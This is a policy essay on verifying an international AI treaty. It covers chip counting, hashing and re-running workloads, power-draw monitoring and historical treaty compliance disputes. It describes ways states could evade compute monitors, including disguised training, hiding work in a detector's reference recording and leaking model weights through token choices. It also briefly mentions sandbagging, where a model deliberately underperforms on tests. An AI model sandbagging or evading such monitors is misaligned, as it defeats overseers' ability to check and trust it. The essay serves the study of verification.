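Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should aim to make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Counting chips can in principle meet that aim. If inspections leave a cheat with only 320 hidden H100s, a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 25 years instead of 90 days. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the cheat would do better to wait about two and a half years, when the same ability would take only 10^24 FLOP and the 320 chips could produce it in three months. At threefold a year, the wait is a little over four years. A good registry can therefore delay a cheat by years, which may be what the parties want, but the delay will end unless they keep finding hidden chips.

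Older chips are the most likely to stay hidden. Owners bought them before any registry existed, many have changed hands, and they have no tamper-proof location feature, which can't be added without first finding the chip. But they are slower and use more power for the same work. A secret 10^26 run on A100s would take over 100,000 of them and 93 megawatts, which satellite images would have a fair chance of revealing. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, chips sold before the registry began will make up an eighth of the total after three years. Their absolute number won't fall much, though, and that number matters more than their share if the threshold is falling.

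A cheat can also split a training run across many sites. Developers can let groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally, which reduces the traffic between sites. Seven sites with 5,000 H100s each, drawing about seven megawatts per site, could together complete the 10^26 run. So could 100 sites with 320 chips each, drawing less than half a megawatt per site. If splitting the run wasted 30 per cent of the computing, the cheat would need 46,000 chips instead of 32,000, which would hardly deter a government. Inspecting only large data centres would encourage this kind of evasion, so the registry has to count chips at small sites too, even if inspectors seldom visit them.

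Scattering chips across many sites makes leaks more likely, and better engineering does not remove this risk. Every site needs people to install the servers and pay the electricity bill, and they may wonder what the machines are for. Suppose each site has a 0.5 per cent chance per quarter that somebody there tells an outsider. One site would probably stay secret for decades. With 100 sites, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39 per cent a quarter, which is more than the 28 per cent that the earlier example required. The 0.5 per cent rate is a guess, and it would be lower in a military programme in a closed country, where the staff are loyal or frightened. But the risk of leaks is a reason to pair the registry with the protected channel for whistleblowers, because a cheat who spreads chips more widely to hide them from satellites has to rely on more people to keep quiet.

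## Checking what the chips are used for without exposing secrets

An inspector cannot learn by counting the chips in a data centre whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The direct way to find out would be to read the code, the training data and the model itself, but no government would let a rival do that. An inspector cannot carry off a missile, but the weights of a frontier model may fill only a terabyte, which fits on a memory card, and the ideas behind the training take up even less space.

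### Why proof and secrecy conflict

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons by agreement. Inspection has to reveal enough for the other side to catch cheating, but not so much that it gains a military advantage. If any inspection that could catch cheating would also give the other side that advantage, there may be no amount of inspection that both sides can accept.

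After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors could therefore never reassure the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could track. The Cold War treaties described earlier fit this pattern, since the superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they expected to reveal little.

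The earlier formula for deterring a cheat shows how exposing secrets can undo a deal. Suppose that inspection reduces a state's security by a fixed amount in every period, whether or not it cheats. The deal is then worth less to the state, but the temptation to cheat stays the same. For the patient state in the earlier example, the required chance of detection was one third. It rises to two thirds if exposure removes half of the deal's value, and detection must be certain if exposure removes two thirds. Closer inspection therefore raises both the chance of catching a cheat and the chance needed to deter one.

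States can avoid some of this exposure. Scher and Thiergart advise them to build AI data centres apart from ordinary data centres and military sites, so that inspectors see less of anything else. Harack and colleagues raise the option of delaying checks until the secrets have lost some of their value. But a year's delay would not deter the impatient state in the earlier example, because cheating would give it a year's head start.

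### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear negotiators faced the hardest version of this problem, because a warhead's design is itself secret, and they mostly avoided it. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that past treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and included warheads only through agreed counting rules. New START's counts of covered warheads did not confirm that each one was genuine.

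Since the 1990s, scientists have built instruments that could check sensitive items without exposing secrets. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes a sensitive measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such a system for plutonium from weapons programmes under their Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway worked on another between 2007 and 2015. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* describes their device, which determines whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample is above a threshold, without disclosing classified information.

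With an information barrier, the inspector may suspect that the host has rigged the device to show a pass, and the host may suspect that the device stores more than it shows. Physicists at Princeton looked for a measurement that contains no secret. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes how they adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The inspector beams neutrons through the host's warhead and a reference warhead and compares the results. The host loads the detectors beforehand with the exact complement of a genuine warhead's pattern, so a genuine warhead produces a flat, uninformative reading and a fake produces an uneven one. According to R&D World, a later device called CONFIDANTE lets the inspector measure in real time with an instrument that the host has not loaded with secrets.

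No treaty has used any of these instruments to check a warhead. The Trilateral Initiative lost political support while its members were still unsure how to authenticate the equipment and what would count as irreversible. Engineers demonstrated a prototype only in 2009. AI verification will probably also need years of joint trials before a treaty can rely on it. The Princeton method's dependence on a genuine reference is another weakness that matters for AI. A host who passed off a fake as the reference could get identical fakes through every later test.

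### A record that neither side can rewrite

Harack and colleagues proposed a way to do for computing what the information barrier does for plutonium. Their scheme puts recording hardware in each party's data centres and adds a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. As the operator works, the recording hardware turns the data involved, including code and model weights, into hashes, which are short strings calculated from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. The inspector receives only the hashes.

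Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator brings the original data to the neutral data centre. Computers there recalculate each hash to check that the operator has not altered the data, re-run the work to see whether it produces the declared result, and test whether it followed the rules. Only the verdict leaves the data centre. The inspector can keep the tests secret so that the operator cannot prepare for them, but both sides must be able to examine the system that runs them. Otherwise the operator could not rule out that a test was designed to steal the model.

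The recording could happen inside the chips, using security features that some already have, or outside them, in the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the network option, which sits on the lines that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's header where an operator could hide a message, using random numbers that both sides helped generate. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message. Then it hashes the contents and sends the hash to the inspector over a separate fibre. An optical splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives.

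The design's main attraction is that neither side has to trust a chip the other side made. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding little, but they have not yet tested the full design. The device also records only what enters and leaves the building, and an illegal model doing research inside would need to send out only its findings, which could be very short.

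### How many re-checks are enough

Inspectors cannot re-run everything, but they can re-run a random sample. As in the earlier formula for sampling chips, if a fraction p of the records is false, k random re-checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, however much work the site does. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1 per cent of the records.

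Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, which can do about 3.1 × 10^26 useful operations in 90 days on the earlier assumptions. The operator hides a forbidden training run by declaring it as other work, such as answering customer queries. The table shows how many re-checks are needed for a 28 per cent chance of detection, which would deter the impatient state in the earlier example, and for a 95 per cent chance.

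| Size of the hidden run | Share of the site's work | Re-checks for a 28% chance | Re-checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32% | 1 | 8 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.2% | 11 | 92 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.32% | about 100 | about 930 |

If the operator divides the quarter's work into 100,000 equal pieces, the 930 re-checks take less than 1 per cent of the original computing, or about 930 chips for the same 90 days. Smaller pieces would need fewer chips but more storage, because re-running a piece of training requires the exact state of the model at the start of that piece. A million snapshots of a one-terabyte model would fill a million terabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to divide both training and answering into blocks that a checker can re-run independently, inside a protected area of a chip.

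These figures hold only if the inspector recognises a false record when re-running it and the forbidden work appears somewhere in the records.

### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Computers round numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers. An inspector who required an exact match would often accuse honest operators.

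Karvonen and colleagues reduced the problem by controlling the randomness. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each token partly by chance. If the operator and the inspector agree on the random numbers in advance, the output is almost fully determined. The inspector then runs the finished answer back through the model and checks whether each token is the one the model would have produced. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether an operator had substituted a heavily compressed copy of the model. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different types of chip.

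The remaining tolerance would let an operator smuggle out a message by encoding it in the choice among plausible tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. If a site with 200,000 chips produced 2,000 tokens per chip per second and the operator controlled every answer, about 40 megabits could leak each second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would fix this. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that does so for a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

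Small variations also cause false alarms. If each re-check of an honest record has a one in 10,000 chance of failing by accident, an honest operator facing 930 re-checks a quarter would fail at least one in about 9 per cent of quarters. Under the formula for false alarms, ending the deal after any failure would raise the required chance of catching a cheat from one third to about 69 per cent for the patient state. A failed re-check should therefore lead to another re-run on identical hardware, and to an accusation only if the discrepancy persists.

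### Finding work that nobody declared

A cheat could also leave the forbidden run out of the records and declare the chips idle. To catch this, inspectors need an independent measure of how busy the chips are. Electricity use is the obvious choice, because a meter on the supply cable needs no access to software and reveals nothing directly about a model's contents.

Power measurements are a poor guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) showed in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the voltage and even the data, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore save energy on the declared work and use it for hidden work. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they calculated that, in the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the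 machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work can use a faster number format. A schedule they constructed hid at least 41 per cent.

If inspectors are also allowed to re-run the declared work under the conditions they observed, the limit on hidden work falls to about 6 per cent of capacity. That is a large improvement, but 6 per cent of 100,000 chips is 6,000 chips, which could complete a training run of nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a run of that size will be enough in a year to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

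Power readings are much better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm using two readings a second. The meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

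In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor to the cable feeding one Nvidia H200 and trained a detector only on the permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, across five methods of disguise. In continuous monitoring it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That false-alarm rate is low for one chip, but across 100,000 chips it would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also used a small model and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

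The detector has the same weakness as the Princeton warhead test. Its reference is a recording of permitted work on the operator's own chips, so an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can cause the detector to accept training as permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to a recording of about 28 minutes was enough to hide one kind of training from the detector, which gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and repeat it without warning.

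Sensors can also reveal too much. Researchers have reconstructed the structure of AI models from the magnetic emissions of the chips running them. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 readings a second, and a host might reasonably fear that those readings contain other information. A host would more easily accept a site-wide meter that takes two readings a second.

Scher and Thiergart explored another option, limiting the links between groups of chips. Chips that train one large model must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users need to send out only text. If inspectors limited each eight-chip server's connection to one gigabit a second, answering users at 2,000 tokens per chip per second would use about 26 megabits a second, even with a generous allowance for the data packaged with each token. Exchanging a terabyte of updates would take 2.2 hours per training step,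 or about two and a half years for 10,000 steps. Inspectors would learn only the layout and speed of the cables. But developers can exchange updates less often and compress them. Exchanging them every hundredth step with tenfold compression would cut the two and a half years to about a day. A limit on links would therefore have to be far stricter, or serve only to support other checks.

### Secure chips, mathematical proofs and interviews

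Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected area and produces a signed statement of what software the chip is running. An inspector could use that statement to confirm that the chip ran approved code, without seeing the model's weights or the customers' data. But the worry about back doors that hampers location checks applies here too. According to a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite, no single inspection technique can rule out a built-in flaw when the adversary is highly capable, and nobody can patch a hardware flaw after manufacture.

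Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need to trust the chip. The operator's computer produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, and the inspector checks the proof without seeing the model. Strict proofs are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters, which implies about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. *TensorCommitments* (2026) likewise reports that strict proofs take minutes per query. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that takes milliseconds, relying on the statistical fact that models with clearly different outputs also differ in their internal calculations. This method only covers answering, while a treaty on AI development mainly needs proofs about training.

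Interviews need no new technology. Inspectors question engineers separately, then compare their answers with one another and with the records to check whether the declared account is consistent. The host can keep technical details out of the interviews by agreeing on the topics beforehand. Interviews work best when the host wants to prove its innocence. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, it allowed inspectors to go "any time, anywhere", and they reconstructed the history of the programme. A cheating state would choose and coach the staff whom inspectors meet, so interviews would work better alongside the protected whistleblower channel described earlier.

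### How close the methods are to use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups most of these methods into six layers: security features in chips, devices that tap the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and because the layers are largely independent, a cheat would have to defeat all six. If each had a 20 per cent chance of catching a breach, together they would have a 74 per cent chance.

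But false alarms add up too. If each layer had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest state, the chance of at least one of the six doing so would be 11 per cent. By the earlier formula, the treaty would then need a detection chance of 79 per cent, more than the layers provide. Extra layers help only if inspectors check an alarm from one layer against the others before anyone acts.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Evidence by late 2026 |
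|---|---|---|---|
| Recording network traffic | Hashes of what entered and left | The contents | Detailed design, not yet tested as a whole |
| Re-running samples | Whether sampled records are true | Model, code and data, if the neutral site is secure | Works well for answers; a pilot on one rack is under way |
| Measuring power | Whether the chips seem to be training | Contents, though fast sensors may leak some | One real chip, and simulations of a site |
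| Limiting links | Layout and speed of cables | Everything the chips compute | Well-understood equipment, weak against efficient training |
| Secure chip features | That approved code ran | Weights and data | On sale, but rivals do not trust each other's chips |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a model gave an answer | The model | Fast versions cover answering only |
| Interviews | Whether staff accounts agree | Topics outside the agreed list | Ready, with uncertain results |

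The main papers give different estimates of how soon the harder methods could work. Harack and colleagues, the most optimistic, think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, but that new features inside chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but warned that states could probably get round the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the quickest to set up.

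In November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, grouped the methods into three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say only that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing. That caution is understandable in a paper meant for both governments, and a list of approaches that Chinese and Western researchers agree on may be more useful at this stage than a timetable.

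*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports the more cautious view. It compares each hardware method's feasibility with its usefulness for verifying a treaty. It finds that most of the methods best suited to treaties are speculative or still need research, while those that companies could deploy now would help little.

Engineers have only recently begun to test these methods on working systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Adversarial trials like this are a better test of a method's value than accuracy figures from cooperative tests, because a treaty has to withstand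 a state that is trying to cheat. On present evidence, "several months" looks realistic for a demonstration device but not for a system that could resist a government.

An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely mainly on people, inspections and intelligence. Scher and Thiergart reached the same conclusion about low-tech methods. The agreement could still require parties to store hashes of their work from the start, so that inspectors could check the early years once the neutral data centre exists. A state expecting that check has some reason not to cheat in the meantime, although the long delay makes the deterrent weak.

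### What inspectors still could not check

These methods all track large amounts of computing, but some progress in AI needs very little. A researcher can think of a better training method and test it on a few dozen chips that no inspector visits. Stopping the exchange of ideas would require each government to let the other surveil its people, which neither would accept. A treaty can limit how much computing a state uses to exploit new ideas, but inspectors cannot verify whether researchers have found any.

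Permitted work can also serve a forbidden purpose. If a declared model is used to design its successor, a re-run would confirm only that the model produced the declared text. To detect the forbidden use, inspectors could run an agreed program in the neutral data centre that sorts sampled text by subject. This is the most plausible way to check the waiting period discussed earlier. But the program would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary software engineering, and the companies would have strong reasons to dispute how it does so.

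Inspectors cannot verify a model's intentions either. They could show only that a particular model received a particular score on a particular test. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, among the open problems in evaluation. Repeating the test would not expose it, because the model would perform just as poorly again. Brundage (2026) and a large group of co-authors argue that even domestically, people outside the leading companies have no dependable way to check those companies' safety claims.

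Baker and colleagues therefore separate two questions: whether a state followed a technical rule, and whether the rule makes anyone safer. Verification can answer only the first, so drafters should word the obligation as something a re-run can confirm, such as "the model scored below this level on this test", rather than as a promise that the model is safe or under control.

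## Deciding whether a treaty was broken when there is no judge

If inspectors find that a data centre's records do not match its power use, somebody still has to decide whether this proves a breach. Parties to treaties without a court have used four methods. Each government can judge the evidence for itself. The parties can discuss it in a consultative commission, a standing body that cannot impose a ruling. An international staff of experts can report the facts, or a council of governments can vote.

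How governments decide whether a breach occurred affects deterrence as much as inspection does. A state tempted to cheat cares about the chance that others will react, which is the chance that inspectors catch the breach multiplied by the chance that governments then accept the evidence. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of breaches but governments accept the evidence in only half of those cases, the chance of a reaction is 30 per cent, which is less than the one third needed to deter the patient state in the earlier example.

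| Method | What it needs | Main case | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party decides | Good intelligence and willingness to show it | Russia's 9M729 missile | Other states may suspect a pretext |
| A commission talks | Two governments that both want to keep the treaty | The Krasnoyarsk radar | The accused can block any conclusion |
| Experts report facts | Access, and staff whom both sides accept | Chemical weapons in Syria and Ukraine | The accused attacks the experts |
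| Governments vote | A majority and no hostile veto | Iran's nuclear programme | Allies protect the accused |

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help shoot missiles down. The two governments discussed compliance privately in the Standing Consultative Commission.

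In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart that it violated the ABM Treaty, according to a classified report described in the Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet Union answered that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

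Soviet officials knew that their space-tracking explanation for the radar was untrue. According to *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the American arms-control expert Michael Krepon, which draws on a book by two former Soviet officials, a legal site such as Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff therefore chose a cheaper place inland and prepared the space-tracking story as cover. An internal note from December 1986, in a George Washington University collection, admitted that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into Soviet territory.

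Most of the pressure that produced this admission came from outside the Commission. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration played down the Commission in its first term, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder. Well-known American supporters of arms control, including Gerard Smith, who had led the treaty negotiations, rejected the cover story in print, so Moscow could not easily dismiss the complaint as the work of hardliners. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted a new agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that in August 1988 the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" while the radar stood, and threatened to call it a material breach.

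Both governments then looked for a way to let Moscow back down without humiliation. Soviet officials had considered dismantling the equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international space research centre. The US State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested letting the Soviet Union salvage some of its investment and issuing a joint statement on the treaty. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state that the radar was for early warning and that Moscow would dismantle it. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation of ABM", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

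The Commission gave the United States a place to keep repeating a precise complaint, but the Soviet Union gave way because Gorbachev wanted something else more than the radar. The delay was tolerable because a radar takes years to build and cannot be moved, so the evidence was as good in 1989 as in 1983.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces its collapse. American officials suspected a Russian violation as early as 2008, raised the issue with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014, without naming the missile or giving evidence. Russia denied that any such missile existed until the United States published its designation,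 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then said the missile had a range of less than 480 kilometres.

The evidence was harder to show than a radar. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. The tests revealed a banned weapon only when considered together. No neutral party had the flight data, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

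The INF Treaty's consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 for the first time since 2003 (Tabirian 2016, *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*). Both sides brought complaints, but neither changed its position then or at a second meeting in December 2017. *A Forced Decision* (Moscow Times, 2019), an American defence of the withdrawal, cites more than thirty approaches to Russian officials and six meetings of technical experts.

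In January 2019 Russia offered to display its 9M729 missile if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Russia displayed the missile's canister anyway, but American and NATO officials stayed away because seeing the canister would not show how far the missile could fly. Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February, and it ended on 2 August.

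With the commission deadlocked, the United States had relied on its own judgement. Doing so is lawful, but it persuades other governments only if they see the evidence. NATO's foreign ministers jointly endorsed the American finding in December 2018, more than four years after the United States announced it.

Krasnoyarsk and the INF dispute each took about six years, which is too long for an AI treaty. By the earlier formula, if the temptation to cheat is three times the value of the deal and detection is certain, the impatient state (δ = 0.7 a year) will cheat when the reaction takes more than about ten months, and the patient state (δ = 0.9 a year) when it takes more than about two years and nine months. The INF Treaty survived a longer delay partly because Russia had less to gain from the missile. James Mattis said in 2017, shortly before becoming US defence secretary, that the missile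 would give Russia no significant military advantage.

### From inspectors to the Security Council

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), expert inspectors report to a Board of 35 governments, which can vote to find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the inspection duties it accepts under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board can then report the state to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency cannot impose penalties itself. The Council can, unless a permanent member vetoes them.

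The nuclear safeguards system worked quickly against Iraq in 1991. Inspectors with special powers imposed after the Gulf War uncovered a secret enrichment programme, and the IAEA Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July. The UN Security Council, where no permanent member was protecting Iraq, condemned it unanimously in August.

North Korea had some protection in the UN Security Council. In 1992, samples taken by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused the inspectors access to two waste sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors reported it to the Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to comply, and China abstained. The Board reported North Korea again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first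 tested a nuclear weapon.

Iran has gone through the process twice. After an opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. Russia and China voted for the report and later for sanctions. The second case concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Board found non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, followed by the United States. Reporting Iran to the Council required a separate resolution, as the Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains. The Board passed it on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, compared with five months in the first case.

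The IAEA voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China opposed, and the Arms Control Association judged Council action unlikely in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the 15 members supported it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). When the Council met on Iran in October, Russia rejected the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

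Meanwhile, the facts became harder to establish. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and the agency has been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium since June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador calling safe access "materially impossible" because of the air strikes. Whatever Iran's motives, a state that bombs or hacks a rival's data centre would give the rival a similar reason to refuse inspection. An AI treaty should therefore forbid attacks on declared sites, as India and Pakistan's 1988 agreement does for their nuclear installations.

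The UN Security Council could still help enforce an AI agreement against a smaller state that no permanent member protects, but not against the United States, China or Russia.

### Chemical weapons: facts, blame and an unused inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each party the right to demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

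The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* also requires the host to record vehicles leaving the site and let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No inspector may come from the accusing or the accused state. The host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, but must then try to prove another way that it is hiding nothing relevant. The inspectors report the facts and how well the host cooperated. The Executive Council, made up of governments, then considers whether there was a breach.

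No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) keeps staff ready for one. An accuser has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source, and a search that finds nothing may help to clear a guilty state. The Executive Council can consider charging an accuser for the inspection if it abuses the procedure. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the 2018 attack on Douma instead of launching air strikes. Russia could not have vetoed the inspection, though it could have vetoed a Security Council resolution.

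Naming the violator has proved even more contentious than inspecting. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. According to the Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy*, the team found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine and that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard. In October 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and it disbanded.

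OPCW members then voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation assign blame itself. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that Russia's UN ambassador opposed the decision. That November, members voted 82 to 30 against a joint Russian and Chinese plan to scrutinise the new powers. The OPCW's new investigation team blamed Syria's air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia rejected the team's conclusions.

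The same division between facts and blame appeared in Ukraine. The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that someone there had used tear gas, which the Convention bans in war, but it did not say who. Ukraine investigated a September 2024 incident with OPCW help and sent its report to all 193 member states. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls the investigation the first to link the gas to the Russian military. According to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026), Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

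### Drafting choices for AI

An AI treaty could have a technical panel report measurements, such as how much power a site drew and how many sampled records failed a re-check, and leave each government to decide whether they show a breach. China and Russia, which have fought hardest against giving international staff authority to assign blame, may find a factual report easier to accept. But some findings would show a breach by themselves, and governments may dispute those. If the panel reports that 32,000 undeclared chips ran as one machine for two months, the host will probably dispute the count.

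The inspected country will have less to dispute if both sides hold the same evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two laboratories analyse a sample taken off-site, and the inspected country can keep a duplicate. For AI, both governments should receive the hashes and power readings as the equipment produces them, so that neither can later claim the other invented them. Shared records matter more for AI than for missiles or radars because an operator can switch its chips to innocent work within minutes.

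The treaty should use numbers and physical features to define the events that open a case. The Soviet Union could claim its radar was for space tracking because the ABM Treaty exempted radars built for that purpose, while the internal Soviet note based its conclusion on the direction the antenna faced. Terms such as "frontier research" or "significant discrepancy" would invite the same kind of excuse.

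Suppose the trigger is three failed re-checks in 1,000, and each honest record has a one in 10,000 chance of failing by accident. An honest operator would set it off in about one of every 6,500 quarters. An operator with 1 per cent of its records false would set it off in 99.7 per cent of quarters. With 0.32 per cent false, the share for a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP in the earlier example, it would do so in 62 per cent. Even with an exact limit, the parties can dispute the facts. The INF Treaty's limit of 500 kilometres was clear, but the two sides disagreed about how far the missile flew.

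Governments should name the panel of experts when they sign the treaty, before anyone knows who will be accused. Iran withdrew its approval of some IAEA inspectors, and an AI treaty should prevent parties from doing the same to panel members during a case. Members should also stay in office until the parties agree on successors. Otherwise one government could empty the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. If nationals of the accuser and the accused do not vote, a dispute between the United States and China would be decided by experts from other countries whom both had approved.

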